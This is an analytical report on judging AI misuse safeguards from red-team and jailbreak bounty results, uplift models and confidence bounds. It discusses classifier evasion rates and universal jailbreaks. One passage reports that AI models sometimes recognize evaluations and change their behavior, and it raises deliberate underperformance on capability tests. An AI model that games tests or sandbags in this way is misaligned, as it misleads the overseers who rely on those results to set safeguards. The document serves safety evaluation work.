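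The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. The exercise therefore showed that classifiers could resist this group for this long, but not that a version practical enough for customers could do so.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Anthropic's web post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of effort on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who never passed it.

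Anthropic notes two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in production it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

The demo's result is compatible with the earlier one. If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, which is a crude assumption, and the true rate in both exercises was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, an exercise of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. Applying the 3/*n* rule to the hours in the earlier exercise shows only that the rate was probably below one per 1,570 hours, and the demo's result is consistent with that.

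Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an implementation of the old design with three newer ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
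|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, which judges outputs in the context of inputs | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage system, with a cheap screen before a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The production system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial and went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest of the four, but that rate is based on a single discovery. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance is 48%. The researchers also changed the bounty's terms and questions during testing. The production system may well be better, and tests on stored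 attacks suggest that its main components work well together, but the red-team counts alone don't show that it is better.

Dividing successes by attempts can also make a weakness look smaller than it is. One success in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.0005%, but the person who succeeded had found, after 30 hours, an attack that worked on most of the questions.

A footnote about the two-stage system may be the most useful sentence in the paper for anyone reviewing a sufficiency claim. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, omits the experts' findings and reports that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak in the final system. A reviewer would want to know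 whether the same experts attacked the final system, and for how long, because their results would be more informative than another 100,000 attempts by bounty participants.

Anthropic's more recent results concern Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with classifiers for cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. The two sides evidently disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak, which a clear requirement should have settled beforehand.

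Fable 5 returned around the beginning of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique. If 1% of attempts still got through, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 tries. Account bans therefore matter even when a classifier is very good, because they can limit the number of tries.

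When the model returned, Anthropic also published a draft scale for jailbreak severity. In September, it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the model's successor, Fable 5.1. To interpret that result, a reader has to know what separates a critical jailbreak from a merely serious one and how hard people looked for critical ones.

### Automated attacks, outside testers and experts

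A developer can also use a program to search for attacks, for instance by having one model write attacks on another. If the program finds nothing, that supports the claim that this method fails with this much computing power. Programs can make far more attempts than people, but they may mostly recombine attacks that have already been described. Sharma and colleagues gave their attack-writing model descriptions of known techniques and trained the classifiers on its output. That was sensible, but if the same program later failed to beat those classifiers, the result would mainly show that the training had worked. The company's weekend without a successful attack is also weak evidence about an expert using his own program, the combination that defeated the two-stage system.

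Outside testers are valuable because they have no stake in the launch date. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the findings. The models were already public, so the findings could not have informed the decision to release them. Cunningham and colleagues thank Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their classifiers, but don't say what each of them found, so the acknowledgment can't be counted as a test result. The company's reviewers should ask for the outside laboratory's own report, including which version it attacked, for how many days, how much it knew about the design, and whether the company could edit the findings.

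Somebody also has to judge whether an answer that got through would help an attacker. Expert judgement can support a claim about this when a real trial would be dangerous or illegal. There are far too many answers for experts to read, so developers usually have an AI model do most of the grading. After the public demo, Anthropic found that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. That error is small for most purposes, but on 3,000 prompts it would mean about eight wrong verdicts, too many to support a claim of "below 0.1%".

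Other grading errors are harder to count. Sharma and colleagues concede that their grader had trouble telling harmless knowledge from information that would really help an attacker. According to Kumari, the November paper says that AI judges may overlook harmful details, favor longer answers, or rate a response as safe because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking these judges against human experts.

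The experts can also misjudge how much an answer would help. Someone who has secured networks for twenty years may find a leaked answer trivial, even though the requirement concerns people who have never built a working exploit. If the company's two specialists trained together and read the same summary, their agreement provides little more evidence than one opinion, just as 100 variants of a template may provide little more than one prompt. The company would learn more by giving them unlabeled answers from the guarded and unguarded models and asking which ones would help an amateur and why.

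### Two filters that each miss 5%

The company has one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, so the AI Security Institute describes testing the components separately and then combining the results, a step that is easy to get wrong.

Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 5% of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 get past the input filter. If the filters' errors are independent, the output filter stops 95% of those 500 and lets 25 through, for a combined miss rate of 0.25%. If the output filter misses exactly the attacks that the input filter misses, all 500 get through, and the combined miss rate is 5%, the same as with the input filter alone.

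Even a modest correlation between the two filters' errors greatly raises the combined miss rate. At a correlation of 0.2, the combined rate is 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 1.2%, nearly five times the rate for independent filters. Two classifiers that one team trained on the same examples could easily have errors that correlated. The company should therefore measure how often the output filter misses attacks that got past the input filter, instead of multiplying the two filters' separate miss rates.

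We can do this calculation with results from Sharma and colleagues, who replayed a sample of prompts from their first exercise against different sets of safeguards. About 14% succeeded against a model with only its safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that were still getting through. That is an improvement, but the quarter it missed is a much larger share than the 5% in the invented example.

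Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing safeguards that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier for conversation text with a probe, a simple detector that uses the model's internal activity. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers, the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the text classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose the weight for each using the test data, which may make the result look slightly better than it should, although equal weights did nearly as well.

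Stored attacks can still understate how often both safeguards miss the same attack, because attackers who face both will keep looking until they find something that passes both. The company should also have its red team attack the full combination, even if the exercise has to be short.

### Checking the test against the deployment

Each test result describes the system as it was tested, under the conditions of that test. The company should compare that system and those conditions with what it plans to launch, starting with the exact safeguard settings. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks roughly in half. The researchers had not seen this kind of variation in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. A company that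 tested this model with reasoning on and launched it with reasoning off would underestimate the attack success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that customers who connect their own software get a refusal instead, unless they turn that option on. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report different results for "Fable 5".

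A safeguard can also fail because it was installed incorrectly. In Sharma and colleagues' first exercise, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a deployment error. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful output, but some of it still reached the participants. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, so the company needs to run at least some tests on the live configuration.

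The company also has to check whether its testers were as skilled and motivated as the attackers in the requirement. Sharma and colleagues paid participants as soon as they got answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and acknowledge that people with better incentives might have found stronger attacks. The company can check a red team by having it attack an older version of the safeguards that has a known weakness. If the team misses that weakness, its failure to break the new version is not very reassuring.

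The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of testers. In the first exercise, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so Anthropic could have made the same classifiers look much better or worse by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered. The model may also do well simply by recognizing test questions if they appear in its training data.

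A model may even recognize that it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic reported in its 2026 Risk Report that its models sometimes recognized evaluations and changed their behavior. Anthropic thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers currently believe. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which might lead its developer to conclude that it doesn't need strong safeguards.

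Refusal training is the safeguard most exposed to a model's awareness of being tested, because the model itself decides whether to refuse. A separate classifier is less of a worry, but it may still respond to phrases that are common in test prompts and rare in real attacks. The company can rerun the test with prompts rewritten to resemble ordinary traffic. If the refusal rate falls from 99% to 90%, the company should use the 90% figure in its argument and allow for the true rate being even lower, since Anthropic acknowledges that the available measures of this awareness are imperfect.

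## Arguing from test results to a level of risk

The company knows what each of its tests supports, but the results are in different units from the requirement. The red team can report that getting a useful answer past the safeguards takes 12 hours on average, while the requirement limits successful attacks. Twelve hours would probably deter someone acting on a whim, but it might hardly slow down someone willing to spend a year.

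*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues, May 2025) works through one way of estimating a level of risk from red-team hours. The paper's hypothetical developer measures how much time safeguards add to an attack, then estimates how many attacks would fail for lack of time. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, describes the method as one path among several.

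### The claims, from the top down

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant with its safeguards does not increase the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold, T. Risk here means expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. A developer whose framework describes risk only in words, such as "high", must first put numbers on those words. The researchers suggest reducing the risk to the level that a model without safeguards would pose at a lower capability threshold.

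The calculation subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, so T is a threshold for marginal risk. A developer with an absolute requirement should compare that requirement with the total risk instead.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The assistant can raise this risk above T only by helping novices along one route to harm | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
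| C2 | With the safeguards in place and the developer's policies followed, the risk through that route stays below T | C2.1 to C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise | Its written policies |
| C2.2 | The evaluations do not underestimate the risk over the coming month | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
| C2.2.1 | The main red-team exercise is conservative | The next four claims |
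| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | A comparison of the two, and expert assessment |
| C2.2.1.4 | Red-teamers are on average more skilled than novices, with competitive resources and good incentives | Hiring criteria, pay and access |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasoning and published research |
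| C2.2.2 | The developer has not overestimated the time that bans cost attackers | A separate red team, and expert assessment |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model does not underestimate the current risk | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.4 | The model also covers the coming month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail | A simulation, and expert assessment |
| C2.3 | The resulting estimate is below T | Calculation |
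| C3 | The safeguards stay in place and keep working | Written policies, and the lack of any outsider likely to remove them |

(The paper's numbering has no C2.2.1.1.)

The measurements come from tests of what the model can do without safeguards, from the main red-team exercise, and from a separate exercise on account bans. The developer uses them in C2.3, where it compares its estimate with T. Most of the other claims concern whether the developer is interpreting the measurements correctly. Eleven claims in the table have no claims beneath them, and six of these depend directly on expert assessment.

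Because the developer is imaginary, the entry for several of these claims is just "expert assessment". A real developer would have to record who the experts were, what they read and where they disagreed. Without that record, more than half of the argument's foundations would be impossible for a reviewer to check. If the experts overlooked a second route to harm, C1 is false, and the red team could test the first route for a year without producing any support for C0.

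C2.2.1.3 is hard to judge because it depends on how many answers a novice could use in a day. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every day against newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a good jailbreak could get through all the test requests before the next update, so during the exercise the developer also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests. The researchers call this conservative because their imagined experts think a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. If a novice could benefit from thirty, the safeguards in the test would be stronger than the ones customers get, and the test would overstate how safe the deployed system is.

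In 2025 it was possible to argue, as in C2.2.1.5, that models did not appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. Anthropic has since found that its models sometimes recognize tests, so a developer making the same claim now needs new evidence.

### How many hours an answer costs

For the main exercise, threat experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attack, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. They keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled over time. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the exercise.

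Letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests gives them an advantage over a real attacker, who needs particular answers at particular times. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* also describes a less generous version, in which red-teamers get the requests in the order an attacker would need them. This is more realistic but requires working out that order.

Banning red-teamers during the main exercise would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make their results vary more, so the imaginary developer bans nobody. Instead, it tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid detection. A separate red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Some methods, such as buying a stolen identity, would be illegal to test, so experts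 have to estimate how much time those would save. The developer needs to run this second exercise only once for a given set of identity checks.

Suppose that in the invented company's main exercise, each useful answer costs 12 hours of work on jailbreaks, and a red-teamer would have lost an account after every fourth answer. In the ban exercise, a new account takes 16 hours to get. Bans then add 4 hours per answer, for a total of 16. (These figures are invented, like all those in the worked example below.)

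Adding up the hours like this can overstate the delay, because an attacker might open ten accounts at once or work on something else while waiting for approval. It can also understate the effect of bans, because some people will stop altogether once they think the company might report them to the police.

### The uplift model

The company still has to work out what 16 hours per answer does to the number of successful attacks. The researchers' uplift model uses these quantities:

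- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected harm per successful attempt.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the probabilities that an attempt succeeds after time t with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with a guarded one.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests that an attacker makes per unit of time when no safeguards get in the way.
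- E(r) is the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered.

Threat experts estimate *a*, *D*, f(t) and p_none(t). They use the capability tests to estimate p_pre(t) and *Q*. Only E(r) comes from the safeguard evaluation. Four equations then give the uplift, U, which is the risk that the guarded assistant adds (the integrals run over all values of t from zero up):

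1. U = R_post − R_none
2. R_none = *a* × *D* × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
3. R_post = *a* × *D* × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
4. p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integral in equation 2 is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the harm per success gives the expected harm per year. Equation 3 calculates the expected harm for the guarded assistant in the same way.

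Equation 4 uses the red team's result. An attacker who has made *r* requests to an unguarded assistant has spent time r/Q and has some chance of success. With safeguards, the attacker must spend an additional time E(r) to reach the same chance. Some attackers will have given up by then, and f(t) determines how many.

The published version of equation 2 has p_pre, the success curve for the unguarded assistant, under the integral. The paper defines p_none as the success curve with no assistant deployed, but none of its four equations uses it. With p_pre in equation 2, the model would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, so the uplift could never be positive and every assistant would pass. The version above uses p_none, which matches the paper's definitions.

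### A worked example

Suppose the company writes a second requirement, for a rarer and more damaging attack by people working alone. The company sets the harm of each success to 1, so the risk is the expected number of successful attacks per year, and it allows the assistant to add at most 0.1 to that number. Its experts expect 20 attempts a year, lasting 2.5 months on average. They think each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without the assistant, and 1 percentage point with an unguarded assistant.

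Without the assistant, the expected number of successes is 20 × 2.5 × 0.001, or 0.05 a year. With an unguarded assistant it is 20 × 2.5 × 0.01, or 0.5. The unguarded assistant would add 0.45 a year, well over the limit.

Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes one useful request per eight-hour working day. The safeguards add 16 hours of evasion per answer, so the same progress takes 24 hours of work, or three working days. The attacker therefore gets a third as far before giving up, and expected successes fall to 0.5/3, or 0.167. Subtracting the 0.05 that would have happened anyway leaves an uplift of 0.117, so the company fails its requirement.

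To pass, the company has to reduce expected successes to 0.15, which requires slowing attackers by a factor of 0.5/0.15, or 3.33. That means 18 hours and 40 minutes of evasion per answer instead of 16. The company could, for example, leave its classifiers alone and tighten the identity checks until a new account takes about 27 hours to get.

If the number of attempts doubles to 40 a year, expected successes double to 0.1 without the assistant and 1.0 with an unguarded one. The company can then allow 0.2 in total, so the safeguards have to slow attackers by a factor of 5, to 32 hours per answer. A rise in attempts could therefore make safeguards fail a requirement they met days earlier, even if no one has found a new jailbreak.

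The example assumes that all attackers are equally good at evading safeguards, although the red team produces a separate curve for each member. If the safeguards slow half of the attackers by a factor of 1.5 and the other half by 4.5, the average factor is still 3, but the expected number of successes rises from 0.167 to 0.222, and the quicker half account for three quarters of them. The company should calculate the risk from each red-teamer's curve and then average the risks, because averaging the curves first would obscure how much of the risk comes from the quicker attackers.

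The risk also depends on whether a safeguard delays attackers on every answer or only once. If finding a jailbreak takes 1⅔ months and it then works indefinitely, an attacker who gives up after 2.5 months loses two thirds of the available time, the same as with a threefold slowdown. If instead half the attackers give up after one month and half after four, the first half never find the jailbreak, but the rest have 2⅓ months left to use it. That gives 10 × 2.33%, or 0.233 expected successes, and an uplift of 0.183.

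The shape of the success curve can make an even bigger difference. The example uses a straight line, so each month of work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If progress builds on itself, so that twice the time gives four times the chance, slowing attackers threefold cuts their chance of success ninefold. With the same 0.05 and 0.5, the uplift would be about 0.006, and the company would pass easily. If most of the benefit comes early, so that it takes four times as long to double the chance, the uplift would be 0.239. Red-teaming can't show which curve is right, because it measures how long the answers take to get, not how much they help.

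### Six assumptions

The model makes six simplifying assumptions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* acknowledges that some of them are false but maintains that a developer can make all six conservative, meaning that any error makes the estimated risk too high. For the invented company, that might look like this:

| Assumption | How it could be false | A conservative choice |
|---|---|---|
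| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | An attacker needs only a few answers | Make a separate argument for quick attacks |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | News of one attack inspires a wave of others | Use the number for a bad year |
| Attempts are independent | One attacker publishes a jailbreak and the rest use it | Assume everyone has the best jailbreak the red team knows |
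| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes | It attracts more attackers or makes each success more harmful | Use higher values of *a* and *D* in equation 3 than in equation 2 |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, despite the safeguards | They skip blocked questions and look up those answers elsewhere | Let red-teamers choose the easiest requests |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | Someone who is stuck needs fifty answers in an afternoon | Test a range of values, since the cautious one differs between parts of the argument |

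The fourth assumption seems the least realistic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a comparable model with six parameters, including the number of people in each group, the share with the technical ability, and the share who would try in a given year. In his scenario with more capable AI, he doubled the share of science graduates who would try, because people who know that an AI greatly improves their chances may be more willing to try. He warns that ignoring such interactions could mean greatly underestimating the risk.

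In the worked example, doubling the number of attempts raised the required factor from 3.33 to 5. That calculation assumed that the extra 20 attackers would have made attempts even without the assistant. If the assistant attracted them, the risk without it stays at 0.05, and the required factor rises to 6.67. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats increases in the volume of attacks separately from increases in their efficacy. A developer could similarly use different numbers of attempts for the scenarios with and without the assistant.

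Independence between attempts matters less than its place on the list suggests. If attempts are correlated but each keeps the same chance of success, the expected number of successes stays the same and only the variation from year to year increases. A shared jailbreak does raise the expected number, because it increases everyone's chance of success at once.

The conservative estimate of the number of requests per day, *Q*, is high in one part of the argument and low in another. A footnote in the paper recommends an upper bound, which makes sense for the rule about updating the safeguards after a certain number of successful requests, since a higher *Q* gives red-teamers longer with each jailbreak. But in equation 4, with the unguarded success curve held fixed, a higher *Q* makes the safeguards look better, because the attacker has to get more answers past them to make the same progress. If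 the company's attackers need an answer only every other day, 16 hours of evasion per answer slows them by a factor of 2 instead of 3, and the uplift is 0.2.

This is also why the method works badly for attacks that need few requests, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. Suppose an attacker can work mostly from public sources and needs only three answers from the assistant over 2.5 months. Evading the safeguards takes 16 hours per answer, which adds 48 hours to a 600-hour attempt, a slowdown of only 8%. The same red-team result that nearly passed before now gives an uplift of 0.413, more than four times the limit.

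Attacks that need few answers may also be over before a developer can respond, and the researchers leave this problem open. They offer a partial solution for harms that can be caused in too many ways to test them all. The developer can choose a task that is especially easy, or especially close to harmless work, and argue that anyone who can't get help with that task can't get help with the others. For example, a company worried about malicious software could test requests that look like ordinary programming. It would still have to defend the claim that the other malicious requests are harder to get help with.

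### Guessed numbers

Even if all six assumptions held, the company would still rely on estimates that nobody can check closely. The table shows the worked example recalculated with one estimate changed at a time.

| Changed estimate | Uplift if safeguards triple the time | Slowdown needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 3.33 |
| Success without the assistant is 0.2% per month | 0.067 | 2.5 |
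| Success with the unguarded assistant is 0.5% per month | 0.033 | 1.67 |
| Success with the unguarded assistant is 2% per month | 0.283 | 6.67 |
| There are 2 attempts a year | 0.012 | None |
| There are 200 attempts a year | 1.167 | 8.33 |

An error in the harm per success has the same effect as an error in the number of attempts, because the model multiplies the two. The second row shows that a developer who tries to be cautious by raising the estimate of what attackers can do unaided makes the assistant look safer, because more of the harm would have happened anyway. A cautious developer uses a low estimate for attackers without the assistant and a high one for attackers with it.

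Uncertainty as wide as a range from 2 to 200 attempts is normal for rare attacks. Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five highly rated forecasters review his estimates. Their typical 90% ranges spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people capable of an attack, two for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. For some parameters, two participants gave ranges that did not overlap. Righetti found the evidence especially weak on how many people would turn to this kind of violence, which the company needs to know to estimate the number of attempts per year.

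Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should focus on studies with human participants that measure how much a model increases someone's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Such studies could provide better evidence for the success curves and replace some of the guesses about p_none and p_pre. But a success rate of 0.1% per month is even less practical to measure directly than the one-in-100 rate in the company's cyber requirement, so the company would again have to test one stage of the attack and argue from that stage to the whole attack.

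Inferring a level of risk from a test result is also a large step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. A company that used the fivefold figure directly in its risk model would be ignoring everything else that can stop an attack.

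In the same comparison, superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, forecast the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. The company therefore shouldn't assume that the people who know most about an attack are also the best at estimating its probability. Specialists may still be better at spotting a route to harm that the assessment has missed, so the company could ask both groups.

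Some researchers have asked experts to estimate the level of risk directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that participants also forecast the risk under various mitigations. This approach avoids equation 4, but it has no obvious way to use a red team's result. If the company's safeguards turned out to make attackers spend 10 hours per answer instead of 16, the company would have to ask the experts again.

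### An uncertain model, or none

The researchers call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details.

The defense is convincing if the company uses the model to find out which factors matter. The worked example showed that slower access to new accounts could make up for an imperfect classifier, and that the same safeguards would hardly hinder an attacker who needs three answers. The company might have missed both points if it had only described its protections as "robust". The defense is much less convincing if the company uses the model to certify a close result. If it tightened its identity checks until the uplift came out at 0.099, it would pass by 0.001, based on estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

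Making every estimate pessimistic, the obvious remedy, can lead the company to hold back a model that meets its requirement. Suppose the company doubles the number of attempts to 40, the average attempt to five months, and the unguarded success rate to 2% per month. The safeguards then have to slow attackers by a factor of 13.3. Suppose the original estimates were right and the safeguards slow attackers by a factor of 6. The true uplift is 0.033, a third of the limit, but the pessimistic estimates give 0.467, which is over the limit.

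*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that evaluations as conservative as this risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. False alarms also harm safety, because managers who have seen several will be inclined to overrule the next one. The paper leaves reliable evaluations that don't depend on heavy conservatism to future work, but it suggests ways to make parts of the test more realistic. For example, red-teamers could lose time whenever they submit wrong information, as an attacker who acted on it would. In the meantime, the company can run the calculation with both its best guesses and its cautious ones. If the model passes either way, the choice of estimates hardly matters. If it passes only with the best guesses, the company knows which estimates need better evidence.

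### When experts can do without the model

If evading the safeguards takes very little or very great effort, the result may be easy to interpret without the equations. For example, threat experts might readily see that jailbreaking the assistant takes more time than its answers would save.

In the worked example, the experts need only the red team's hours and a rough estimate of how much time the assistant saves. An attacker without the assistant needs ten months to reach the chance of success that an unguarded assistant provides in one, so a month's worth of answers saves nine months. If extracting those answers takes more than nine months, or 72 hours per answer, the attacker would do better without the assistant. The experts can reach this conclusion without estimating how many people will attack, how long they will persist or how much damage they would do, as long as the assistant doesn't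 attract attackers who would not otherwise have tried. If an answer takes 500 hours to extract, the conclusion could hold even if their estimate of the time saved is badly wrong.

The argument that "no novice would spend 40 hours on one answer" sounds similar but is weaker. An answer that takes 40 hours to get still saves more time than that, so the claim depends on how patient attackers are. An expert who makes it has estimated f(t) without writing the estimate down, so a reviewer has no figure to question. At the company's actual figure of 16 hours per answer, two experts could reach opposite verdicts on whether the effort is "prohibitive" without discovering that they disagree about the number of attackers.

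Righetti favors combining qualitative analysis with numerical estimates. In his view, qualitative analysis adds detail and draws on national security expertise, while numbers show the overall uncertainty and which premises experts disagree on. His reviewers first estimated each parameter, then saw what their estimates implied, and finally gave an overall judgement. They were free to depart from the model in that judgement, and several did. The company could ask its experts to follow the same steps and write down their reasons, since an expert who rejects the model's result may know something that the model leaves out.

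GovAI sketches an alternative to a single risk figure. Evaluators would combine results across all the safeguards into composite "safeguard levels" and judge whether a deployment is adequate against different threat actors. The company wouldn't have to guess how many people will attack next year. But somebody would have to decide which level is enough for a model with a given capability, and that decision still depends on how much harm the attackers who get through are likely to do.

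## Working out how much confidence the argument supports

Suppose the company does find 299 test teams, and none of them succeeds. From these results, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one attacking team in 100 would succeed, or with 99.9% confidence that fewer than about one in 44 would. The company can be surer of the second claim because it allows for a higher risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer can choose between a strong claim with relatively weak support and a weaker claim with better support. Someone who sees only the risk figure can't tell which the developer chose.

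These percentages account only for chance variation in the test results. The company's confidence in its claim also depends on whether the teams resembled real attackers, whether the replica network was realistic, and whether anyone overlooked another route to the same harm. Somebody has to judge those factors because they can't be calculated with a statistical formula.

### A small risk and a 5% doubt

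A developer can combine risk and confidence in a single figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for doing so, citing a 2018 publication of the International Atomic Energy Agency on software in nuclear plants:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_wrong

Here P_ok is the confidence that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_wrong is the risk if it isn't.

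Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the probability of failure is at most 0.001, and knows nothing about what happens if that is wrong. It must assume failure is certain in that case, so R_wrong is 1. The overall bound is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from the 5% chance that the 0.001 limit is wrong. Improving the safeguards tenfold, to a limit of 0.0001 at the same confidence, would therefore lower the bound only to 5.01%, while raising confidence in the original limit to 99% would lower it to 1.1%.

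On this basis, the company's 95% confidence in a success rate of one in 100 gives a bound of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 5.95%. For the 50 teams it expects, that means an average of up to about three successful attacks, while the requirement allows fewer than 0.5.

The company can lower the bound by finding out how bad things would be if its argument were wrong. Suppose it could be certain that at most one team in ten would succeed even with the safeguards switched off. R_wrong is then 0.1, and the expected number of attacks falls to 0.73. If the company also had evidence for a rate of one in 200 rather than one in 100, still with 95% confidence, the expected number would fall to 0.49 and the company would just meet the requirement. The safety margin it considered when writing the requirement would be useful here.

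A conservative calculation is only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so a bad result shows which unfavorable possibilities the evidence has not ruled out. This is true of the first of these bounds, though it may seem absurdly pessimistic because nobody expects every attack to succeed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls a similar reaction misguided.

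But a different starting assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose an analyst thought before the tests that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After 299 clean trials, she would also be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100. But she would put the chance that the next team succeeds at 1 in 301, so she would expect 0.17 successful attacks from 50 teams instead of three. If the trials resembled real attacks, her answer is more sensible, because 299 failures in a row practically rule out a high success rate. The pessimistic bound is the right one when the doubt is about the trials themselves. If real attackers know a trick that none of the teams knew, the trials don't measure how often that trick works.

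Developers also have to decide how to count a failure they have fixed. If one of the 299 teams had succeeded, the company would probably have repaired the weakness and been tempted to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. The company would then need 473 trials in total, with no further successes, to make the same claim.

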